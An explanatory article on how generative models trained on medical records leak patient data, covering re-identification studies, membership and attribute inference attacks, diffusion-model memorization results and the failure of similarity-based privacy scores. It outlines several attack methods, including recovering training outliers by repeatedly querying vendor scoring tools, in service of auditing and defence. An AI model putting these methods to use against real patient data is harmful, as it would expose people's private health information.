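# Privacy leakage from generative models trained on medical records, and how rule-based synthetic data changes the risk

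## Synthetic patients and what counts as a privacy leak

Synthetic patient data are artificial health records, made to resemble real ones without being the record of any real person. Researchers use them to form hypotheses and build prototypes when they cannot get real records soon enough, or at all. Several public bodies already release such data. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) lists a synthetic version of the US National Institutes of Health's COVID-19 cohort, synthetic cancer data from Public Health England and synthetic birth records from Israel's national registry.

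Researchers want synthetic data because real patient data is hard to obtain. Access can take months, and Pilgram and colleagues cite studies in which researchers who wanted patient data for a meta-analysis got it between 0% and 58% of the time. Privacy law is the main obstacle, but not the only one. McDuff, Curran and Kadambi point out in *Synthetic Data in Healthcare* (2023) that hospitals pay to acquire their data and have had little reason to give it away. Custodians often have no patient consent to rely on for data from routine care. They also have reason to be cautious. In April 2026 UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 British volunteers, discovered participants' records for sale on a Chinese consumer website. The listings were removed, apparently before anyone bought the data.

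### Why removing names is not enough

The traditional remedy is de-identification, which means deleting names, addresses and other direct identifiers. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital that removes 18 listed identifiers may share the remaining data without the law's restrictions. But the remaining data can still identify people through quasi-identifiers, which are facts such as age, sex, postcode and month of admission that an attacker can plausibly learn from elsewhere. No single quasi-identifier identifies anyone, but a combination of them often does. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated that 365 birthdays, two sexes and about 78 years of life give 56,940 combinations of date of birth and sex. The average five-digit US ZIP code has only about 25,000 residents, so many of them must have a combination that nobody else in their ZIP code has.

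In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney (2015) tried this on a real file. For $50, Washington State sold anyone a list of the 648,384 hospitalizations in the state in 2011, with 88 fields for each. The list had no names, but it included the patient's ZIP code, age in years and months, hospital, month of discharge and diagnoses. Sweeney collected 66 newspaper stories about people in hospital, mostly after car crashes and assaults. The stories covered 81 people, not counting those treated in other states. A typical story gave a name, an age, a home town and the date of the accident, which Sweeney used to find the person's date of birth and ZIP code through an online public-records search. A program then looked for hospital records that agreed with the known facts, and counted a match only when exactly one record fit.

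It found a match for 35 of the 81 people, or 43%. A news reporter reached eight of the 35 by phone, and all eight matches were correct. Ten of the 35 records contained sensitive entries such as venereal disease or drug dependency, although most of these patients were in hospital because of a road accident.

Sweeney started from people whose accidents had been in the news, so the 43% is not a rate for patients in general. The file was also more detailed than HIPAA's standard for public release, which allows only the year of a date and usually three digits of the ZIP code, but does not bind state agencies. Washington has since restricted the full file to applicants who pass a review. Employers and neighbours can know the same kind of details that newspapers print. An employer, for example, knows when its staff were on hospital leave. UK Biobank tells its participants that identification always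 remains possible, but that it takes specific, matching information from another source. In March 2026 a Guardian reporter had that information about one volunteer, with the volunteer's consent. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, a month and year of birth and the details of one major operation were enough to find the volunteer's hospital diagnoses.

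### Two ways to make a synthetic patient

Sweeney's method works only if the file contains a row for the person in the newspaper. A synthetic file has no such row, which is its basic appeal. There are two different ways to produce a synthetic file.

A neural generator is a neural network trained on real records to produce new ones. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its output follows the same patterns as the real records. Once trained, the network can produce any number of synthetic patients. The developer needs the real records for training, and each one can influence the weights.

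A rule-based generator builds synthetic patients from written states and probabilities and is not trained on individual records. The best-known example is Synthea, an open-source program that simulates a patient's life from birth. A rule might be that 70% of patients with a certain tumour have surgery within a month of diagnosis. The 70% is an aggregate statistic, meaning a count, mean or proportion computed over a group of people.

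In *Automatic Extraction of Rules for Generating Synthetic Patient Data*, Appenzeller, Terzer and colleagues (2025) derived Synthea rules from German cancer registry reports. They argue that information about real records can be reconstructed from a model trained on them, unless the developer adds protection such as differential privacy (a mathematical limit on any one person's influence) during training. They also argue that rules containing only aggregated information prevent such reconstruction.

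The first half is only a claim that reconstruction "cannot be ruled out", not an estimate of how often it succeeds. In *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026) found that established attacks did not work against generators of intensive-care data that were trained on enough patients. To the second half, Appenzeller and colleagues add the condition that the data behind the rules must themselves meet suitable privacy metrics, which would be unnecessary if aggregation were always sufficient.

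### Kinds of leak

People use "leak" for several different events. Here are the records of an invented HIV clinic with six patients.

| Record | Age | Sex | District | Second diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–39 | F | North | none |
| 2 | 30–39 | F | North | depression |
| 3 | 40–49 | M | East | hepatitis C |
| 4 | 40–49 | M | East | hepatitis C |
| 5 | 40–49 | M | East | hepatitis C |
| 6 | 70–79 | F | South | alcohol dependence |

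Age, sex and district are the quasi-identifiers. Suppose the clinic publishes this table unchanged, and a neighbour knows that Anna, who is 74 and lives in South, is a patient there. Only record 6 matches, so the neighbour can identify it as Anna's and learn of her alcohol dependence. Assigning a name to a record in this way is called identity disclosure. If the neighbour did not know that Anna went to the clinic, the match would be less certain. Record 6 could belong to another woman of her age in South, because a person who is unique in a sample may not be unique in the population. This uncertainty was small for Washington's file, which covered nearly every hospitalization in the state.

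k-anonymity is the classic defence. It requires that at least k people share every combination of the chosen attributes that occurs in the data. In the table two women share the first combination and three men share the second, but Anna has hers to herself, so k is 1. If the clinic deletes her record, k rises to 2. It could also keep her and merge age groups and districts until she has company. Either way the protection has a hole in it. The three men in East are indistinguishable from one another, but they all have hepatitis C. Anyone who knows that Boris, a 45-year-old from East, is a patient learns his second diagnosis without having to work out which record is his.

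If the clinic instead keeps the table private and publishes synthetic patients, an attacker has no real rows to match to names and has to rely on inference.

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given person's record was in the original data. One simple version measures how close the nearest synthetic record is to what the attacker knows about Anna, and counts her as a member if it is suspiciously close. Because the original data here covers only people with HIV, being a member means that Anna has HIV, whereas membership in a dataset drawn from a whole city's population would reveal very little. Zhumagambetov and colleagues note that datasets covering one disease are very common in medicine, and they give future employment as an example of what a patient could lose.

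This harm depends on the attacker not already knowing the diagnosis, but Pilgram and colleagues found that the usual tests don't meet that condition. The tests draw their targets from the same population as the training data, so in the HIV example the attacker would already know that every target has HIV. Yet the people who run these tests often justify them by describing an attacker who discovers somebody's HIV status. The share of targets whose records are in the training data can differ greatly between the two situations, and the attacker's best possible success rate changes with it. A low risk score on these tests is therefore poor evidence about Anna and her neighbour.

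A reconstruction attack goes further and recovers hidden values in a person's record. An attack that targets only one value is usually called attribute inference. The neighbour could search the synthetic file for women in their seventies from South, notice that nearly all of them are dependent on alcohol, and conclude that Anna is too.

Some neural generators write a patient's history one event at a time, predicting each event from those before it. An attacker can use a more direct method on these, entering the part of a history that he knows and letting the model continue. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, tried this on a model they had deliberately overtrained on just 1,000 patients, to check whether their test would detect memorization. Given enough of the history, the model reproduced the next stretch of the training patients'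 records almost perfectly, while its accuracy for other patients stayed low. The result demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how often a normally trained generator behaves this way.

### Learning about a population, learning about a person

Not every correct guess about a patient is a privacy leak. If a study links smoking to heart disease, its readers can guess more accurately whether a smoker has heart disease, even if that smoker took no part in the study. The finding itself exposes participants no more than other smokers. A synthetic dataset that prevented such guesses would be useless, because its purpose is to preserve these patterns. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026), which examines when synthetic data count as anonymous under European law, makes the same distinction. It defines a violation as data revealing significantly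 more about a person than they would have without that person's record.

To measure memorization, a tester runs the same attack on people in the training data and on similar people outside it. The memorization gap is how much better the attack does on the first group. Pilgram and colleagues give an example with a yes-or-no diagnosis, scored on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If an attack scores 0.9 on members and 0.6 on non-members, it is using information from the members' own records. A score of 0.9 on both would reflect only a strong medical pattern. A gap alone is not enough to count as a leak, because an attack that does no better than guessing on members gives the attacker no useful information.

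Boris and Anna fall on different sides of this line. If most men like Boris at HIV clinics everywhere have hepatitis C, a guess that he has it will probably be right whether or not his record was used. Nothing about women in their seventies from South would lead anyone to expect alcohol dependence, so if it appears repeatedly in the synthetic file for exactly that group, it very likely came from Anna's record. Unusual patients are therefore most at risk, and an average over all patients can hide that risk. For medical AI models in general, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) found that membership attacks succeed disproportionately often against underrepresented groups, and that aggregate scores can severely understate the risk to an individual.

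Population knowledge can still cause harm. An insurer can charge every smoker more because of a study that most of them never heard of. Pilgram and colleagues' panel agreed that such harms need a broader ethical framework and that a privacy metric should not penalize them. That seems right. By the same reasoning, if a rule in a rule-based generator holds for thousands of patients, it is not a leak just because it helps somebody guess one patient's treatment.

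### What the attacker holds

An attacker's options also depend on what the publisher releases, which at a minimum is the synthetic records. *Finding Connections* (2026), a paper on membership inference, describes a broad class of attacks that need only the released table and sometimes a reference dataset. It treats this as the relevant case for private data release because a data holder is unlikely to disclose the generator. Ganev and De Cristofaro, however, write that vendors typically used the model to make one dataset and then discarded it only until about 2022. Newer products let customers query the model, draw unlimited data from it and ask for particular kinds of record. Both accounts can be true, since a registry may post only a file while a company sells access to its model.

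Prompt access of this second kind is considerably more powerful than access to the published file alone. Instead of hoping that the file contains women like Anna, the neighbour can request thousands of such records, or enter the start of Anna's medical history and see how the model continues it.

An attacker who has the model's weights can run the model on their own computer, without query limits, and calculate exactly how probable it makes any record they want to test. *Safeguarding biomedical AI* (Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang, 2026), a review of privacy technology for medical AI, lists reconstruction of the training data as the threat to expect when a developer releases a model.

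For a rule-based generator, the counterpart of the weights is the rule file, which lists the states, probabilities and delays that the program follows. Developers often publish this file, as Appenzeller and colleagues did when they released theirs as open source. One attraction of the approach is that readers can inspect every number, but this also gives an attacker the fullest kind of access from the start. The attacker can read the exact probabilities in the file instead of generating patients to estimate them. If the invented clinic wrote its rules by age, sex and district, the rule for women in their seventies from South would give alcohol dependence a probability of 100%, an aggregate statistic computed from one patient's record.

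## How neural generators come to store patient records

Training a neural generator means adjusting its weights so that it gives the real records a higher probability. The invented HIV clinic has six patients, three men with identical entries and three women whose records all differ. To score a generator, a developer multiplies the probabilities it gives to the six records. In practice, programs add logarithms instead, which ranks generators in the same order. The generator with the best possible score produces only the clinic's own records, each as often as it occurs in the file. It gives the men's shared entry a probability of 1/2 and each woman's record 1/6, so the product is 1 in 1,728. Suppose another generator puts half of its probability on patients who are not in the file but could well exist, such as a woman in her seventies from South with no second diagnosis. Each real record then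 gets half as much probability, and the score is 64 times lower.

The clinic wants a generator that invents patients, but one that copies real patients' records gets a higher training score. A network with few weights cannot copy because it has no room to store every record separately, so it has to rely on general patterns. A network with enough capacity, meaning enough weights to store each record individually, can copy, and training moves it towards copying for as long as the developer lets it run.

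### Four kinds of generator

Generators differ in how directly training ties them to individual records. A transformer writes a history one event at a time, and training raises the probability it assigns to the event that really came next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole record, so training directly optimizes the score described above. A variational autoencoder compresses each record into a short code and learns to rebuild the record from it. Training adds noise to the code and penalizes codes that are far from a common distribution, which makes it harder, though not impossible, to reserve a code for one patient.

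A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into records, and the discriminator learns to tell these from real ones. Only the discriminator receives real records, so the generator learns about them only from whether the discriminator accepts its output. The discriminator would accept a copy of a real patient's record, so GANs can memorize records too. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) recount in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* that early research linked this memorization to mode collapse, in which a GAN produces only a narrow range of outputs. Diffusion models learn from the data more directly, because they are trained to reconstruct individual records from noisy versions.

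### The best possible denoiser

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise of a known strength σ to a real record and has the network estimate the original. The error is the squared difference between the estimate and the original. To generate a new record, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly at decreasing noise levels until a clean record remains.

For a finite dataset, one can write down the estimate with the lowest average error. A noisy value x could have come from any of the training records, but it more probably came from one nearby. The best estimate is therefore a mean of all the training records, weighted by how well each explains x:

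D(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

Here xᵢ is a training record and wᵢ is its weight in the mean, not one of the network's weights. The formula follows from the fact that adding noise turns a finite dataset into a collection of bell curves, one around each training record. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) state this fact in slightly different notation in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*.

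In a simple example, three patients each have a single lab value, blood creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail. Two have ordinary values of 0.8 and 1.0 mg/dL, and the third has 6.0, a sign of severe kidney failure. Here σ is 0.5, and the generation process has reached a noisy value of 5.5.

| Patient's value | Distance from 5.5 | Weight in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.7 | exp(−44.18) ≈ 0.00000000000000000007 |
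| 1.0 | 4.5 | exp(−40.5) ≈ 0.000000000000000003 |
| 6.0 | 0.5 | exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 |

The weighted mean is 6.0 to more than fifteen decimal places. The best denoiser simply returns the unusual patient's value.

At this noise level, the denoiser can still blend the two ordinary patients. A noisy value of 0.9 gives them equal weights, so the output is 0.9, which belongs to neither. As the noise shrinks, the output moves closer to a single patient's value. At σ = 0.05, a noisy value of 0.95 leads to an output of 0.996, very nearly the value of the patient with 1.0. The best denoiser eventually reproduces every patient, but the unusual one stands out sooner, while there is still a lot of noise. Bonnaire and colleagues note that this solution always recreates training records unless the size of the dataset grows exponentially with the number of values in each record.

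### Why trained networks copy less than that

Real diffusion models often produce new images, so training must usually stop short of the best denoiser. To find out why, Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks with about 4 million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey photographs of celebrities and looked for copies during training. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copies appeared after roughly 300 steps per photograph, which is around step 300,000 for 1,000 photographs and step 3 million for 10,000. A developer who stops between the two points gets good images without copies. At that rate, a model trained on fewer than about 330 photographs would start producing copies before its image quality levelled off.

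At low noise, the output of the denoiser that best fits the training data jumps abruptly from one training record to the next. Neural networks learn smooth functions long before jagged ones, so they first learn a smooth approximation of this denoiser. That approximation is much the same whichever individuals are in the dataset, so a network at this stage has learned patterns in the population rather than individual records. Adding more records makes the best-fitting denoiser more irregular, so the network needs longer to fit it.

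Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger datasets delayed copying even when the networks processed every photograph at every step, so less frequent processing of each photograph does not explain the whole delay. Doubling a network's width roughly halved the delay. Above a certain dataset size, which depends on the network, the network cannot represent the jagged function at all, and longer training does not lead to copying. These results come from tiny photographs and networks of at most 16 million weights, so the exact step counts do not carry over to hospital scans.

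### Which records a model stores

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the best-known theory of why rare cases in particular need memorizing. The theory is about classifiers, which predict a label such as a diagnosis, not generators. Feldman observes that most data contain a few common types and many rare ones. In a dataset of n records, many types will have exactly one example. Some of these types make up about 1/n of the population, so more cases will turn up later, and a classifier that has memorized the one example will label them correctly. Other types are so rare that memorizing the example is useless. A single example doesn't show which kind of type it came from, so a classifier has to memorize all of them to be sure of having the useful ones.

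Feldman measures memorization by comparing how often a classifier labels a record correctly when trained with and without that record. The difference is the memorization gap for a single person. One numerical example has 50,000 records and 50,000 types, with the i-th most common type occurring in proportion to 1/i. About 17% of the records are then the only ones of their type, and a classifier that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. Any method that limits memorization, including the noise that differential privacy adds during training, increases error in this way, mostly for rare groups. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments on image and language classification supported the theory.

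The evidence is mixed on whether generators memorize rare or common examples more readily. Scardace and colleagues cite an experiment in which diffusion models memorized small classes more readily than large ones. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. They trained diffusion models on 20,000 distinct artificial strings and recorded when each string first reappeared in the output. Strings made of common parts reappeared first. With 10,000 celebrity photographs, faces with common attributes also reappeared first.

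This is compatible with the creatinine example, which describes the result if training continued until the network reached the optimum. Before then, the network fits common features sooner because nearly every training step reinforces them. The model still memorized the rare faces, but later. When the dataset had only 1,000 photographs, the model eventually produced copies 98% of the time. The models also reproduced pieces of training strings before any complete one, so a search for complete copies can find nothing even after memorization has begun.

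Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, studied rare features in medical images by adding an artificial mark to one chest X-ray. They trained a diffusion model on a set that included that X-ray and generated 30,000 images. With 875 training images, 47 of the generated images reproduced the marked X-ray, compared with 34 if the model had copied every training image equally often. The count fell to 5 with 1,750 training images and to zero with 7,001, where equal copying would have given about 4. The models either copied the whole image or lost the mark. They showed signs of transferring the mark to new patients only when several training images carried it.

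The prompt strongly affects whether a model reproduces training images. In another experiment, Dombrowski and Kainz trained a model on 38,493 chest X-rays and the radiologists' reports, planted marks in images with unusual reports, and then used those reports as prompts. A mark that occurred in 20 training images appeared in 195 outputs, close to the 200 that perfect copying would have given, and 180 of the outputs reproduced a training patient. In a second run, they planted the marks in images that all had the same common report text, and none of the marks appeared in the outputs. An unusual description can evidently retrieve a stored record. However, a mark that occurred in only one training image never reappeared under any kind of prompt.

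A generator does not always store the record of a patient with a rare feature, and it may well lose the feature altogether. Losing the feature protects the patient but makes the synthetic data useless for studying people like them. If the generator does store the record, the rare feature helps an attacker retrieve and recognize it.

Duplicates have a more predictable effect, because a record that occurs twice gets twice the weight in the formula for the best denoiser. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues first drew wide attention to the problem by extracting more than a thousand training images, including photographs of individual people, from the diffusion models of the time. According to *MemControl* (Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024), Carlini's team generated many images for the same prompt and looked for groups of near-identical results. Duplicated images were easier to extract, although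 Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues point out that duplication did not account for all of the memorization.

Removing duplicates is an obvious remedy for web photographs, but Dutt and colleagues consider it impossible for medical images because scans of different patients look so similar. Many patients also have more than one scan in the same dataset.

### Copies of real scans

The most detailed measurements for medical images are in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* by Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025). They used latent diffusion models, which add and remove noise in a compressed version of each image. Three of their four datasets contained 3D scans: 242 small CT volumes around plaques in the coronary arteries, 904 knee MRIs and 1,000 brain MRIs. The fourth contained 10,000 chest X-rays from 2,587 patients. Dar and colleagues trained seven models in total: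 two widely used designs, MedDiff and MONAI, on each 3D dataset, and a 2D version of MONAI on the X-rays. Each model generated as many images as its training set contained.

A pixel-by-pixel comparison can miss a slightly rotated copy. Dar and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to summarize each image as a short list of numbers that changes little when the image is flipped, rotated or brightened, and measured the similarity of two images as the correlation between their lists. To set a threshold, they compared each training image with real images not used to train the generator, recorded the correlation with the closest one, and took the 95th percentile of these correlations. If the correlation between a synthetic image and a training image exceeded this threshold, they counted the training image as memorized and the synthetic image as a copy.

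On average, the seven models memorized 37.2% of their training images, and 68.7% of the synthetic images they produced were copies. The share of copies is higher because the models produced some patients' images repeatedly. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of training images memorized, then the percentage of synthetic images that were copies. The table includes the GANs and transformers that Dar and colleagues trained for comparison.

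| Training images | MedDiff (diffusion) | MONAI (diffusion) | Transformer | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 242 coronary CT volumes | 43.8 / 91.7 | 40.5 / 83.1 | 49.6 / 66.1 | 5.4 / 5.0 |
| 904 knee MRIs | 40.2 / 76.1 | 48.3 / 87.4 | 58.3 / 83.3 | 12.3 / 13.3 |
| 1,000 brain MRIs | 24.8 / 37.3 | 30.8 / 51.0 | 40.2 / 57.5 | 1.3 / 1.7 |
| 10,000 chest X-rays | not tested | 32.6 / 54.5 | 2.6 / 3.5 | 3.2 / 4.5 |

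To check the detector, a person labelled 100 pairs of training and synthetic images by eye. Depending on the model, the detector found 81% to 100% of the copies and correctly passed 86% to 95% of the other images. This check left out MedDiff's brain scans because they contained severe artifacts, but the averages still include those scans. Dar and colleagues also ran the detector on real images that the generator had never trained on, so any image it flagged was an error. It flagged 2.2% of the brain scans and 5.9% of the X-rays. These error rates are too low to explain the results for the diffusion models.

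A generated X-ray can count as a copy even if it differs slightly from the original. Two experts each looked at 50 of the X-rays that the detector had flagged, and each decided that 6 were not copies. Of the other 44, one expert found 6 that were exact apart from changes such as rotation or contrast, and the other found 13. The rest had small differences, such as missing vessels. These differences may not protect the patient much, since earlier research had matched X-rays of the same person taken at different times, even when the person's condition had changed.

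The percentages also depend on how many images the publisher releases. The detector counted 21% of the training images as memorized when the brain model generated 500 images, and 50% when it generated 2,000. Additional false alarms account for only a few percentage points of the increase.

Dar and colleagues conclude that diffusion models memorize more than the alternatives. Their results support this for GANs but not for transformers, which memorized a larger share of the training images than either diffusion model on all three 3D datasets. The GAN's low figures for 3D scans mean little, because it did not produce realistic scans. On X-rays, the GAN produced images of reasonable quality and its measured memorization rate of 3.2% was below the detector's false-alarm rate, so that comparison fairly favours GANs. Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion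 Images for Classifier Training*, also cite a 2023 study by Akbar and colleagues in which diffusion models memorized brain MRIs and chest X-rays more than a GAN did, particularly when the dataset was small.

Longer training increased the number of memorized images in all four datasets. Dar and colleagues could not reliably detect this increase with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual measure of image quality. FID compares overall statistics of real and generated images, so copies score well. In Dombrowski and Kainz's experiments, FID scores tended to be better for the smaller datasets, where copying was worst.

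Smaller networks memorized less. On the X-rays, a network with 25 million weights memorized 5.1% of the training images, compared with 32.6% for 171 million weights and 30.9% for 270 million. On the 242 coronary volumes, size made little difference, probably because even the small network had enough capacity to memorize them all. Dombrowski and Kainz also saw less copying from smaller networks, but these produced worse images and avoided copying by forgetting rare features. Dutt and colleagues limited capacity by starting from a general image model and training only some of its weights on chest X-rays, in one case as few as 0.019%. This reduced memorization.

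Another remedy is augmentation, or randomly altering the training images. Dar and colleagues flipped the images and rotated them by up to five degrees. In the MONAI models, memorization then fell from 32.6% to 5.6% for X-rays, from 30.8% to 6.3% for brain scans and from 48.3% to 27.1% for knees, but only from 40.5% to 36.0% for the coronary volumes. The X-ray result is about the same as the detector's false-positive rate, although some of the flagged images still closely resembled real patients. Augmentation also damaged the images. Some X-rays lost wires that were visible in the originals, and many brain scans looked unrealistic.

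More data reduced the risk for each patient, but not always the number of patients affected. When Dar and colleagues increased the X-ray dataset from 5,000 to 20,000 images and kept the number of passes through the data the same, the memorized share fell from 54.7% to 17.7%, but the number of memorized images rose from about 2,700 to about 3,500. When they instead kept the total number of training steps the same, which meant a quarter as many passes through the data, the share fell to 5.7%, or about 1,100 images.

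## How records are recovered from models and synthetic datasets

Dar and colleagues could count the copies among their synthetic scans because they could compare them with the training scans. An outsider doesn't have the training data and must work from a synthetic dataset or access to a model, plus some facts about a person. The known attacks differ mostly in what else the attacker needs.

### Deciding who was in the training data

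Suppose the invented HIV clinic now has several thousand patients and publishes a synthetic file. In the simplest attack, the neighbour searches the file for a record suspiciously close to the known facts about Anna. For categories such as sex or district, the neighbour can measure distance by counting the columns that differ.

Distance works badly for ordinary patients. Many synthetic men will resemble Boris whether or not his record was in the training data, because many real men do. An attacker can correct for this with a reference sample, meaning real patients from outside the training data. An attack named DOMIAS estimates how densely synthetic records lie around the target and divides this by how densely real patients lie there:

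score(x) = p_synthetic(x) / p_reference(x)

In an example with invented numbers, the synthetic file and the reference sample each contain 5,000 patients. Within a given radius of Boris there are 40 synthetic patients and 38 reference patients, a ratio of about 1.05. Within the same radius of Anna there are 6 and 1, a ratio of 6. An attacker who counted only synthetic neighbours would pick Boris, but one who compared the ratios would pick Anna, because women like her are six times as common in the synthetic file as in the reference sample.

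The reference patients can come from a different hospital than the training data. Zhumagambetov and colleagues attacked generators trained on MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients from a Boston hospital. They used reference patients first from MIMIC-IV and then from eICU, a database of intensive-care patients from other US hospitals. The attacks worked about equally well with both. Withholding the rest of its data therefore gives a hospital little protection against these attacks.

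In a more laborious attack, the attacker imitates the developer by training many generators of the same kind, called shadow models, half of them on data that include Anna's record and half on data that don't. The attacker summarizes each model's output, for example by the mean and variance of every column, and trains a classifier to tell from the summary whether Anna's record was included. The attacker then applies this classifier to the file that the clinic published. The attack requires Anna's complete record, data similar to the clinic's and knowledge of the clinic's training method, so an auditor could carry it out more easily than a neighbour could.

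*The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) tested two shadow-model attacks and the density attack on one unusual person in a small census table. It scored the attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random case that includes the person above a random case that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Against CTGAN, a widely used GAN for tables, the shadow-model attacks scored 0.65 and 0.80 and the density attack scored 0.56. Scores against four other generators ranged from 0.51 to 0.95, and some runs took more than 120 hours. The results show that the attacks perform unevenly, but because there was only one target, they show little about the risk to people in general.

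### Filling in hidden values

To guess Anna's second diagnosis, an attacker can train a classifier on the synthetic file to predict the second diagnosis from age, sex and district, then enter Anna's values. Any ordinary classifier will work, and the attacker can repeat the procedure for each hidden column. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) point out in *SoK* that statisticians do the same thing to fill gaps in incomplete data, so any improvement in gap-filling methods also improves the attack.

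Their strongest attack starts from such guesses and then adjusts them to one another. If synthetic patients who resemble the target usually have two particular diagnoses together, a confident guess at one raises the attack's estimate that the target also has the other. The improvement is small. On the census data in their main comparison, this attack scored 28.2 on average, and a plain random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, scored 26.5.

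An attacker who can prompt a model with part of a patient's history can generate many continuations and count how often a given diagnosis appears in them. The attacker needs many because each continuation is a random draw, but doesn't need a classifier.

Neither method separates a stored record from a medical pattern, so a tester still has to measure the memorization gap.

### Why similarity scores do not certify safety

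Developers often test the safety of synthetic data by measuring how close its records are to the training data. Before training, they set aside some real patients, called held-out patients. They then check that the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than the held-out patients' records are. They commonly use three scores for this test.

| Score | What it measures | A synthetic file passes if |
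|---|---|---|
| Identical match share | Share of records that exactly duplicate a training record | the share is no higher than for held-out patients |
| Distance to closest record | Distance to the nearest training record | the 5th percentile is no lower than for held-out patients |
| Nearest-neighbour distance ratio | That distance divided by the distance to the second-nearest training record | the 5th percentile is no lower than for held-out patients |

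Ganev and De Cristofaro examined the public material of twelve companies that sell synthetic data. Nearly all claimed to comply with privacy laws. Five offered no differential privacy and relied on scores like these or on filters that delete synthetic records too close to a real one.

A plainly unsafe file can easily pass all three tests. For example, a developer could publish the real records of the held-out patients. The file would pass because the tests use those same records to set the allowed distances to the training data.

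The use of percentiles is another weakness. In a file of 10,000 synthetic patients, the 5th percentile of the distances is roughly the 500th smallest. If 400 of the records are near-copies of real patients and the rest are not close to any real patient, the near-copies don't affect the result. Identical match share doesn't count them either if each differs slightly from the original. Ganev and De Cristofaro built such a file from two-column data. It passed even though it contained every outlier in the training data, shifted by an imperceptible amount, along with a very large number of copies of one harmless point.

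Filters that delete every synthetic record close to a real one can increase leakage, because they leave holes in the data where the real records are. In the two-column data, Ganev and De Cristofaro could identify all the outliers from these holes. With more columns, this works only if the attacker already has a particular record to check.

The scores can also reveal records. Some vendors let customers generate data, edit it and score it again as often as they like. A customer can find out whether Anna's record was in the training data by scoring a synthetic file, adding her record and scoring the file again. If the number of identical matches goes up, her record was in the training data. In Ganev and De Cristofaro's tests, this took under a second and was always right.

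They then recovered records they did not already know. They generated synthetic data, picked a record from a sparse region, and submitted it with about 100 copies of a common record whose distance they knew, so they could calculate the picked record's distance from the combined score. They changed one column at a time and checked the distance until they found an exact match. For five generators, they recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data.

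We can learn little about the generators from this result, because the attack recovered about 79% of the training records in the smallest census table even when the generator drew each value at random from the values in its column. That generator cannot have memorized anybody, so the information must have come from the scores. For the same reason, applying differential privacy only to the generator does not stop the attack. A registry that publishes one file with one set of scores reveals much less. In that situation, the attack recovered 8% to 17% of the outliers in the smallest census table, with at most 32% of its guesses correct, and none from the larger datasets.

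Measures of data quality don't reliably indicate privacy risk either. Golob and colleagues compared reconstruction risk with the usual measures of how faithfully a synthetic table reproduces the real one. More faithful tables tended to be riskier, but for every measure, at least one pair of tables broke the pattern.

Distances can still warn of leakage. Zhumagambetov and colleagues compared how close synthetic intensive-care records came to training patients and to held-out patients, and found that attacks succeeded where the difference was large. Synthetic records that lie much closer to the training patients indicate a problem, but a few patients may be exposed even when the difference is small.

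### Fourteen attacks on thirteen generators

Golob and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison so far of reconstruction attacks on published tables, running fourteen attacks against thirteen methods of producing a safer table, on five datasets. The comparison grew out of a US National Institute of Standards and Technology competition, which they won in 2025. Six of the methods use differential privacy. Two are traditional de-identification methods that edit real records, and the rest generate new ones. The attacker has only the published table and the target's quasi-identifiers.

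Their score gives more credit for guessing a rare value correctly. For a yes-or-no column, it is the average of the accuracy among people whose true answer is yes and the accuracy among people whose true answer is no. An attacker who guesses that nobody has had a stroke is right about almost everyone but scores only 50, because the accuracy is 100% among people who haven't had a stroke and 0% among those who have.

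The generator affected the scores far more than the attack did. On any one table, the three best attacks scored within three points of each other, but the same random forest scored from about 20 to 52 across the tables made without differential privacy.

To measure memorization, Golob and colleagues produced tables from the records of 1,000 people in Adult, a US census dataset. The attacker knew everything about each target except whether their income was high or low. The numbers below are averages over three attacks.

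| Method | How it works | People in the data | People outside it | Memorization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | Deletes records with rare quasi-identifiers, publishes the rest unchanged | 92.8 | 72.8 | +20.0 |
| TabDDPM | Diffusion model | 86.4 | 72.9 | +13.5 |
| Rank swapping | Exchanges values between real records | 81.4 | 68.3 | +13.1 |
| ARF | Random forests | 65.9 | 63.6 | +2.3 |
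| Synthpop | Statistical models, one column after another | 73.7 | 72.1 | +1.6 |
| CTGAN | GAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | +0.5 |
| TVAE | Variational autoencoder | 63.3 | 63.4 | −0.1 |

Only the three largest gaps are statistically distinguishable from zero. TabDDPM produces entirely artificial records, yet it exposed its training data about as much as rank swapping, which publishes altered real records. Cell suppression exposed the most data. It enforces k-anonymity through deletions, but it publishes the remaining records unchanged.

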